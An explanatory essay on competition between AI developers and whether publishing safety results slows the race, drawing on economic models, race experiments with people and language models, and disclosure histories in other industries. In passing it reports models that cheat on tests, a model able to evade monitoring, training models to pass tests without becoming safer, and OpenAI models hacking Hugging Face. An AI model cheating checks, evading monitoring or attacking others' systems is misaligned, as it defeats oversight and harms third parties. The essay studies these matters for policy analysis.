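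Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though success has a negative expected value for them. According to an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but makes it more dangerous above the critical number.

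An earlier model by one of the same economists gives a different answer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that competitors are most reckless when there are two of them, if winning is worth little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. Every competitor releases a product, and the risk of catastrophe depends on the least careful one. Loosening its restrictions improves a competitor's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to decide the winner, while the harm from a catastrophe stays the same.

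Models disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous, so it is hard to say whether disclosure would help by persuading weak developers to leave. In some models, their departure would make the remaining developers safer. In Polborn's model, going from five competitors to two could make the remaining two more reckless.

### What if developers could see each other's safety?

The public information in these models is about capability. Ash learns that Birch has a capability of 0.8, and each then works out what the other will do. Neither sees the other's safety level before choosing its own. Publishing safety test results, such as how often a model cheats, is a different kind of disclosure.

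If Ash could prove that it had committed to a high safety level, Birch might be able to slow down as well. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it can be calculated from their payoffs. In the narrow race, where Ash has a capability of 0.9, Birch has 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, suppose Ash visibly commits to a safety level of 1 before Birch chooses. Ash's performance is then −0.1, so Birch can win with a safety level just below 0.9.

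Ash loses the race, but it gets half of Birch's safety level, or almost 0.45, instead of the 0.2 it could expect from winning dangerously. Birch gets almost 0.9 instead of 0.1. The probability of a disaster falls from 80% to slightly more than 10%. But if enmity were above about 0.87, Ash would mind losing so much that it would refuse to make the commitment.

In Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, firms also have a reason to commit to safety. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Publishing safety results could help convince rivals if the results show that the developer is doing what it promised.

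Seeing a rival's safety level isn't enough to keep a developer from lowering its own. If Ash could change its safety level after seeing Birch choose 0.89, it could win by lowering its own to 0.98. Birch would then have a reason to cut again, and the two would move back toward 0.2. A safety score shows how a finished model behaves, but it doesn't stop the developer from cutting safety on the next one.

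Seeing a rival's poor safety results could also make developers less careful. In Polborn's model, the least careful competitor determines the risk of catastrophe, so the others gain no protection by being more careful. They loosen their restrictions to match, even if they value winning less than it does.

People in an experiment also responded to a rival's lack of care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing companies in two-person races. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more right away, but raised the chance that a winner would lose all the money from the task. Players could see their rival's previous choice and position.

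Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching to the unsafe one were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just developed safely, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis without players' first choices. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, a larger lead raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

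These analyses were exploratory, and the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance both failed. Every player saw the same kinds of information, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an organiser started or stopped publishing it. A player's accident also didn't hurt anyone else, whereas in the models restraint is worthwhile because the danger is shared.

A developer can also learn about its own technology from a rival's safety results. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), two firms have AI systems with similar flaws, and each must decide whether to release immediately or test first. If one firm releases early, the other learns from what happens, so it may wait and let its rival take the risk. But if being first brings a large enough advantage, both may rush to release. Published safety tests could provide some of this information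 before release, although a developer might then rely on its rivals' results and run fewer tests itself.

Most of these models leave out what happens after the first decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) says firms make once-and-for-all decisions in the race modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, and Ash and Birch do the same in the basic race. But developers that release one model after another can punish a rival for cutting corners or reward it for holding back.

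## Does seeing a rival's moves help developers hold back?

Suppose Ash and Birch compete month after month. Each earns $10 million a month if both hold back and $6 million if both race. If only one races, it earns $14 million. If Birch holds back, Ash earns $4 million more that month by racing.

Over two years, whether Ash gains by cheating depends on how soon Birch notices. If Birch notices after three months and races from then on, Ash earns $168 million, compared with $240 million if both had held back throughout. If Birch notices only after 18 months, Ash earns $288 million. Cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than a year, so the threat that Birch will race too works only while Birch still has time to respond. Published results could therefore support restraint even without regret, as long as they quickly show what a rival is doing.

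AI executives have described their own situation in similar terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own.

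### Stopping when the rival will see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop at the same speed until each makes its own decision to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built, with no further risk of disaster.

Suppose another month of development raises a firm's profits by 5% and lowers its rival's by 2%, and the monthly risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. If its rival Birch has stopped, Ash will still continue at a monthly risk of 4%, because a 5% increase in all its future profits outweighs a 4% chance of losing them. Ash will stop once the risk passes 5%.

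Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond this point if each immediately sees when the other stops. When the risk reaches 5%, Ash stops because it knows that Birch will see this, have no reason to continue, and stop too.

Seeing each other's moves limits the race, but the firms still stop later than would be best for both. When both advance for a month, each firm's profits rise by only about 3%, so they would do better to stop together at a risk of 3%. But if Ash stopped then, Birch would gain by going on alone.

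If Birch takes a long time to notice that Ash has stopped, Ash falls behind while the danger continues. When such news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with one unit of time taken as a year, the chance of disaster in a year of racing is 63%. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, racing until disaster is worth 1.2 years, and stopping while the other never stops is worth 0.7 years. Because stopping together is worth so much, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

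When firms learn of each other's moves faster, a milder problem remains, because each firm would like to stop second and end up slightly ahead. But quick detection keeps that extra lead small, and waiting for it is dangerous. The firms still go past the point where they would have stopped with instant news, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the delay gets shorter.

### When faster news makes stopping harder

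So far, each firm has known that the other is willing to stop. Now suppose Ash and Birch each think there is only an 8% chance of that, because the other may be a firm that races whatever happens. They could agree to stop on a certain date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example. It shows how many years of current profits each plan is worth to Ash. The first two plans assume that Birch stops on the agreed date if it is willing to stop at all. The last two assume that Birch races until it sees Ash stop.

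| Average delay before news arrives | Stop on the agreed date | Race until Birch is seen to have stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay, Ash does best to keep the agreement, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. With a one-year delay, Ash does better to wait for proof. But Birch reasons the same way, so neither stops on the agreed date. Stopping first is still worth less than never stopping. With a three-month delay, Ash gains by stopping first, because Birch, if willing, will soon follow.

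At this level of trust, firms can keep an agreement to stop at once if the average delay is more than about 28 months. If it is between 7 and 28 months, they always race to disaster. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they stop. With a three-month delay, the probability that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 56%. If each firm thought there was a 50% chance that the other was willing, that limit would fall below 0.5%.

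In the middle row of the table, better verification breaks the agreement, which is an exception to the lesson that the AI newsletter Import AI (2026) sums up as "trust, but verify". A disclosure rule that cut the delay from three years to one, but no further, could do harm, at least among developers that trust one another this little.

A firm in the example needs little trust in its rival to stop first because the technology is so deadly. With a 63% chance of disaster in a year and instant news of the rival's moves, the firm would stop first if it saw at least a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop too. If the chance of disaster were 45%, it would need to see about a 13% chance, even with instant news.

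A real developer can also resume after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on the race then no longer holds. The threat to resume could keep both firms racing for longer or lead them to stop sooner.

### How long can a developer hide its progress?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Capabilities above a safe level risk disaster, but that level rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Firms are "pacing" when they advance only as fast as the safe level rises.

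Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and the safe level rises at half that speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both keep to the safe level. Both are therefore better off racing if the risk from going above the safe level is less than 5% a year.

If Birch is going to race anyway, Ash loses half of its own 20% growth by slowing to half speed, so it will race too unless the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the firms could either both pace or both race, since each will do what the other does. If they pace, the threat that any cheating will start a race keeps them pacing.

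The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so the paper adds a fixed lag before a rival sees a model. With a one-year lag, Ash could race for a year and gain six months of full-speed development on Birch before Birch could respond. The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last in this example, calculated from the paper's formulas with future profits discounted at 15% a year.

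| Annual risk above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Pacing can't last |
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 12 months |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The lag matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Test scores for released models, such as Gray Swan's, can't shorten it, because the developer may already have a much stronger model in-house by the time they appear. The paper suggests letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, see research inside the company. In the paper's model, firms can benefit from committing to this themselves, because it makes their restraint easier to sustain.

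No firm in this model can make the safe level rise faster by spending more. Holding back means delay, which is only one part of safety investment, so the model doesn't show that disclosure would raise safety budgets. It does suggest that safety research and holding back are connected. If research raised the safe level at 60% of full speed instead of half, pacing could last at risks down to 4%. The model doesn't address whether a developer would pay for research that also helps its rivals.

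### Would a rival believe a warning?

Developers might also hold back because a rival warns them of a danger. If Ash's tests show that the next generation of models can evade monitoring, Ash may want to warn Birch so that both can slow down. But a false warning could also benefit Ash if it slowed only Birch.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two AI labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, if a lab discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse, its rival may stop trusting the evidence they share.

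How much Birch should trust a warning from Ash depends on how often Ash raises false alarms. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and Ash would always warn about a real danger. If Ash would also raise a false alarm half the time when there was no danger, its warning should raise Birch's estimate only to 33%. If Ash would raise a false alarm just one time in twenty, its warning should raise Birch's estimate to 83%.

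According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a rival could have taken this as a warning or as an advertisement. A developer with a similar model could soon run its own tests, but one a year behind would have to take OpenAI's word for it. The developers best placed to believe a warning may therefore be the ones close behind, which in many one-shot race models have the most reason to cut safety.

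Evidence alone may not be enough to make a developer act. In the same model, labs can fall into a trap where they are so afraid of losing their position that they act only at very high levels of risk, and even a compelling warning fails to produce coordinated safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a limited disaster changes little in its winner-takes-all race unless it leads to new liability rules or other measures that change what developers stand to gain. Such a disaster can even speed up the race, though some people expect it to frighten developers into cooperating.

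### Sharing findings instead of scores

Birch can learn from a score that it is behind, but it would take publication of the research behind the score to help Birch catch up. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the race would slow down if every lab published its capability findings at once.

In Gan's model, each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period.

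| Arrangement | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race and keep their findings private | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs publish all findings at once, or follow a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The 0.25% is impatience. It triples to 0.75% because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its research adds. The remaining 7.5% comes from the prize. If Ash has to publish its findings immediately, it can't get ahead of Birch, so the prize gives it no reason to work faster. Its research also advances a shared technology, and Ash then weighs the danger against the time saved the same way the whole industry would.

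Publishing only the scores would leave both problems in place. The labs would still have separate technologies, and the fastest lab would still be more likely to win.

The result depends on complete and immediate publication. Gan notes that delayed release gives the publisher a head start, that labs would have reason to keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, but published findings could also help people who want to misuse it, and a developer might reasonably worry about that more than about the race.

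The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and none of the figures in the table are forecasts. The slowdown in the last row is close to a complete halt, with capability research using 0.06% of the labs' computing power.

Gan's model, like *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fixes safety effort, in this case at 5% of computing power. When Gan raises it to 25% for every lab, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% in response. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster research offsets some of the benefit of the extra safety effort. The labs shift so readily partly because serving customers earns them nothing in the model, so they lose nothing by moving that computing power to research. Even so, a disclosure rule that raised safety budgets could reduce risk by less than the budgets alone suggest.

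### What people and language models do

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose between safe and unsafe development and saw their rival's earnings and accumulated risk after each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner's risk of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

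Seeing the rival's moves matters a great deal in this game. Against someone who always develops safely, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that round carries less than a 7% chance of losing everything. But a rival who sees the unsafe move can respond with one and catch up. Because nobody knows which round will be the last, players can't reliably save their unsafe move for the end.

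Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most common strategy was to develop unsafely in every round. At 60%, it was to start unsafely and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it was to start safely and then copy. Seeing a rival's moves therefore helped developers hold back only when developing unsafely was very dangerous to the developer doing it.

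It is less clear how much the real players copied each other. The analysis planned in advance allowed each pair to have its own general level of recklessness. It found that a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of switching to the unsafe option by only about 1.3, compared with 1.8 in the main analysis, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The lower figure may understate the effect, since a pair may have become reckless because one player copied the other early on.

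In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Each model saw the state of the race and the previous round's choices before choosing. The table compares four of the models with the human players. The last column shows how much the rival's last move contributed to a statistical prediction of each choice from five facts about the race.

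| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last move. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is also misleading, because the model played against a copy of itself. Both copies were almost always unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so the rival's last move mostly reflected the level of risk. Three Gemini models were the least careful, making unsafe choices 73% to 83% of the time.

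Adding competitors had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

These results are weak evidence about how developers would behave. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. They don't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. Choices also depended heavily on the instructions. In the models tested for this, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage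 points.

An experimenter could test the theory more directly by varying how soon people learn about their rival's choices. Some pairs could see each other's choices at once, and others three or six rounds later. The experimenter would also mix in a few computer players that never hold back, to reduce trust. If restraint fell as the delay got shorter and then recovered when news became almost instant, that would be good evidence for the most surprising prediction in *Racing to Ruin*.

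## What happened when other industries published safety results?

Players in a laboratory race decide alone how to respond to a rival's move, but in a company, news about a rival reaches many people, most of whom have goals other than safety. Some researchers have studied how companies react when they do worse than similar companies. Others have studied what happened after regulators and ratings firms published results on workplace safety, mining, pollution, restaurant hygiene and surgery. None of these studies measured regret, but they give evidence on whether publication changed safety and on who made companies respond.

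### How companies respond to falling behind

The main theory comes from the Carnegie School, a tradition of research on how organisations make decisions. As Greve (2023) explains in *Structuring the situation*, managers can't work on every problem at once, so they need a way to decide which to leave alone. For each goal they have an aspiration level, the lowest performance they consider good enough, based partly on their organisation's past results and partly on those of similar organisations. If performance falls below that level, they look for a solution, starting close to the problem, and stop when they find one that seems good enough.

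Suppose Birch's last model cheated in 10% of test runs and its new one cheats in 8%, while its rivals average 2%. If Birch knows only its own results, it has improved and can turn to other problems. If it also sees its rivals' results and gives them half the weight, its aspiration level is 6%, and 8% isn't good enough. Now suppose Ash has slipped from 1% to 2% while its rivals average 8%. Ash has a problem if it looks only at its own history, but if it gives its rivals' results half the weight, its aspiration level is 4.5%, and 2% is good enough. Publication could therefore push a developer that trails its rivals to act, but let one that leads them ignore a decline in its own results.

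This differs from loser's regret, which depends on having missed a profit. A manager who is below her aspiration level looks for a fix without first working out whether matching the rival would have been profitable. But she starts looking after the bad result, while a bidder who anticipates regret bids more beforehand.

Greve writes that organisations usually respond to a shortfall by changing what they do instead of trying harder. A developer might reorganise a team or replace its manager, which could make its models safer without the developer investing more in safety.

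Greve counts well over 200 studies that support the theory, but most are about profits. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, which combines 259 results from 154 studies, finds that responses vary widely. The evidence that organisations search for solutions is stronger than the evidence that they then change anything. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, which analyses 99 studies, finds that responses also depend on whether companies compare themselves with similar companies or with the best ones.

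Managers have some freedom to choose a flattering comparison. Greve notes that when an organisation has several goals or aspiration levels, managers may interpret the results in a way that protects their self-image and do nothing. A developer that takes ten safety tests will probably beat its rivals on a few of them.

### Airlines after a crash

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve tested the theory on airlines, whose managers often have to choose between safety and profit. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, they combined data on airlines' fleets with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They then looked at whether airlines sold and replaced models that seemed less safe. This safety investment is expensive because an airline may have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium.

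After an accident, profitable airlines were less inclined to sell aircraft, even though they could more easily afford to. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Gaba and Greve think this is because another accident or a scandal could put an airline out of business if it is already in financial trouble, while a rich one would survive.

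If AI developers behaved the same way, those short of money would respond most to a poor safety result. But this depends on the result seeming to threaten the company's survival. A fatal crash can threaten an airline's survival, but a model that cheats in 8.0% of test runs is unlikely to threaten Google DeepMind's.

The study measures how airlines changed their fleets, not whether passengers became safer. Greve says in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* that when profits fall, lower-level managers may cut costs in ways that reduce safety, and top managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate. Research described by Corvinus University finds that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. According to BYU, Peter Madsen found that accident risk is highest when an airline is very close to its financial target, perhaps because a small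 saving can then determine whether managers meet it.

The airlines were also not simply reacting to a rival's score. Evidence from railroads is more relevant. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) studied the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate differed from the level it aspired to, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads' accidents.

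Companies can also learn more from an accident than from a score. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes four ways railroads learn from failures, two of which depend on outside agencies that analyse what went wrong. If Birch learns that Ash's model cheats less, it knows that improvement is possible. To know how to improve, it would need a report on how Ash's engineers found and fixed the problem.

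### Who made companies respond?

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave its regional offices a common rule for publicising dangerous workplaces. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the office would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. That April, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, in a region that already used the $40,000 cutoff. OSHA issued a press release describing the plant's missing guardrails and unsafe wiring, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

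*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used the cutoff to measure the effect of these press releases. A workplace with penalties just above $40,000 is probably much like one with penalties just below, except that OSHA issues a press release about the first. Johnson therefore compared later violations at other workplaces nearby in the same sector. A press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at those within five kilometres, a fall of 73%, which implies that the average fell from about 2.3 to 0.6.

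The effect was larger than that of an inspection, which reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of Johnson's study. The effect weakened with distance. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. In the published version, Johnson estimates that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections, while the 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40. The number depends on the method of calculation, but even 40 is large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year.

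Safety itself seems to have improved, not just compliance with the rules. Johnson also counted OSHA inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident, and these became less common at nearby workplaces too. Hiding a death is much harder for an employer than tidying up before an inspector arrives.

These employers had read about a rival that had done badly and probably wanted to avoid the same publicity, whereas a bidder with loser's regret reacts to a rival that did better. They also had little chance to anticipate the policy, because OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoffs.

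Johnson found that the employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. In those areas, even workplaces without a union became safer after a press release. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but only if they have some bargaining power. Reading about a rival was apparently not enough to change an employer's behaviour if nobody could penalise it for being unsafe.

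In mining, the pressure seems to have come from investors. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the securities regulator to include their safety records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11% in mines whose owners had to do this, relative to mines whose owners didn't. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, by Woody, describes a version of the study covering 151 registered owners, in which injuries fell by 13% and productivity also fell. The drop in productivity suggests that the owners gave up some output for safety, much as an AI developer does when it delays a model.

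An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, shows why owners might have cared. When a company disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its value fell by 0.39% on average, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion.

Here the companies that improved were the ones whose records appeared in the reports. The comparison assumes that the two groups of mines would otherwise have followed the same trend. Part of the fall in injuries could reflect changes in how companies reported minor ones, but this concern doesn't apply to the citations, which government inspectors issue.

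Since the safety records were not new, they must have had an effect because they became harder to ignore. This is a little like the salience assumption in the auction theory, that feedback makes a bidder give regret more weight. But in mining, investors may have started paying attention, and managers could have responded to them without feeling any regret. This suggests that moving an AI safety result from a technical appendix to a place where investors look could matter even if every rival had already read the appendix.

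Ratings of companies' pollution are closer to the case of a developer that sees its score beside its rivals'. KLD, a ratings firm, graded American companies' environmental records for investors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) report in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* that Chatterji and Toffel had found that companies with a poor first rating then cut their emissions more than companies that were unrated or rated better. The poorly rated companies may have done so because they disliked doing worse than others, but they may also have feared losing investors or customers.

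Sharkey and Bromley found that companies often reduced their toxic emissions when more of their peers had ratings, although this depended on the company's own rating and often on competition and regulation. Some unrated companies also responded, perhaps because they were copying their rated peers or expected to be rated soon. They had no poor score to regret, and those expecting a rating weren't necessarily anticipating regret.

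The study can't distinguish between these reasons, and industries with many rated companies may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. Companies also report their own emissions to the government. The reductions didn't always require much investment. In Sharkey and Bromley's examples, an electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and an electrical equipment firm reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately. AI developers may also have cheap fixes, and a published comparison could persuade them to look for them. Once they have made those fixes, further improvement is likely to cost more.

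### Did safety improve, or only the score?

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Before then, only about a quarter of restaurants had hygiene good enough for an A. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the change. Customers also became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the drop in hospitalizations, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

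Their estimate, a 20% fall in hospital admissions, became a standard argument for disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the effect disappeared with better data and methods. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before the grades, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same "effect". A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so chance variation in a short study is easy to mistake for a result.

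Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, still found a clear fall compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of the south. Their result could still be right if the grades in Los Angeles had also made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether one county's policy could have affected the whole region so much and so quickly. The outbreak is the better explanation, given the evidence from the neighbouring counties. But this doesn't show that the grades failed, because Ho and colleagues' improved methods could not have detected even a substantial effect.

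Higher scores don't prove that restaurants became safer, because inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The evidence from New York City, which also introduced letter grades, is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the five years before. Inspectors can't inflate that figure, but the study compares one city before and after a change, the kind of comparison that went wrong in Los Angeles.

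Restaurants clearly responded to grades that their customers could see, but the evidence that fewer people became ill as a result is weak. Publishing hospitals' results may even have harmed some patients.

### When a better score means worse care

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that compared hospitals and surgeons by how well their coronary bypass patients did. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studied the effects using national data on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. The cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but also made hospitals and surgeons more selective about which patients they treated. Overall, care used more resources and patients' health was worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards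 had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A surgeon has 100 patients who need an operation. If she operates, 80 of them have a 1% chance of dying and the other 20, who are much sicker, have a 10% chance. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If she turns away ten of the sicker patients, she can expect 1.8 deaths in 90 operations, and her published death rate falls to 2.0%. But if each patient she turns away has a 20% chance of dying without the operation, two of those ten will die on average, and expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

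A report card can adjust for how sick each patient is, but a surgeon may notice a danger that isn't in the patient's records. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm because they studied patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had the operation. If they had studied only the patients who had it, they might have concluded that surgery was getting safer.

Keeping the results private would not necessarily be better, because the same pressure that makes surgeons avoid risky patients also makes them improve their technique. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews later research and concludes that report cards affect both the quality of care and the selection of patients only when the public can see them.

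Economists call this a multitasking problem. When a reward depends on one task that is easy to measure, people shift effort to it from harder-to-measure tasks. The surgeon gets credit for the survival of the patients she operates on, but nobody counts what happens to the patients she refuses.

The same can happen to a safety budget. Suppose Ash spends $40 million on safety, half on dangers that public tests measure and half on dangers they don't. Suppose also that spending on each kind has diminishing returns, and that the safety it buys is the square root of the amount spent, in millions of dollars. Total safety is then √m + √u, where m is spending on measured dangers and u is spending on the rest. An even split gives the highest total, 8.94.

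Now suppose publication makes the measured part count twice as much to Ash, because customers can see it. Ash will maximize 2√m + √u by spending $32 million on measured dangers and $8 million on the others. The safety the public can see rises by 26%, but total safety falls by 5%, to 8.49. Ash would have to raise its budget by 11%, to about $44.4 million, just to be as safe as before publication.

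So even if loser's regret did raise safety budgets, a small increase could leave models more dangerous. The result would be better if the tests covered the worst dangers, or if developers had been neglecting the ones the tests measure. This is a problem even for an honest developer whose model really improves on everything the tests measure. A developer that trained its model to pass the tests without making it safer would end up with a more dangerous model than the honest developer's.

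### What carries over to AI developers

In the workplace study, publicity worked only where workers had the power to use it. Many of the people AI could harm have no such power over the company responsible. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C in its window, but choosing a different AI assistant doesn't stop another company's agent from stealing a person's data. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was another company, not an OpenAI customer.

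Pollution is the closest parallel in this respect, since it mostly harms people who don't buy from the polluter. Companies with poor ratings still reduced their pollution. The ratings were mainly for investors who cared about the environment, but Sharkey and Bromley point out that other investors might also read a poor rating as a warning of clean-up costs, regulation or protests. Investors in an AI developer would have a similar reason to care about its safety results if they expected it to pay for the damage its models caused. If outsiders bore the whole cost, a poor result would be much less useful to those investors for judging their own financial risk.

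There are also far fewer AI developers than workplaces or restaurants. This could make publication more powerful, because each leading developer can follow all the others' results without help from a local newspaper. It also lets a single company shift what the others consider good enough. If there are five developers and one reduces its cheating rate from 8% to 3%, the average that each of the others sees among its four rivals falls by 1.25 percentage points. If one releases a much worse model, that average rises and the other developers look better without having improved.

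The effect of publication is hard to measure with so few companies. Johnson could compare workplaces on either side of a cutoff, and Christensen and colleagues could compare mines with different kinds of owner. Gray Swan's tracker covers the leading developers all at once, so there is no similar group to compare them with. If those developers spend more on safety next year, the cause might be the tracker or the attack on Hugging Face, just as a salmonella outbreak seems to explain what happened in Los Angeles.

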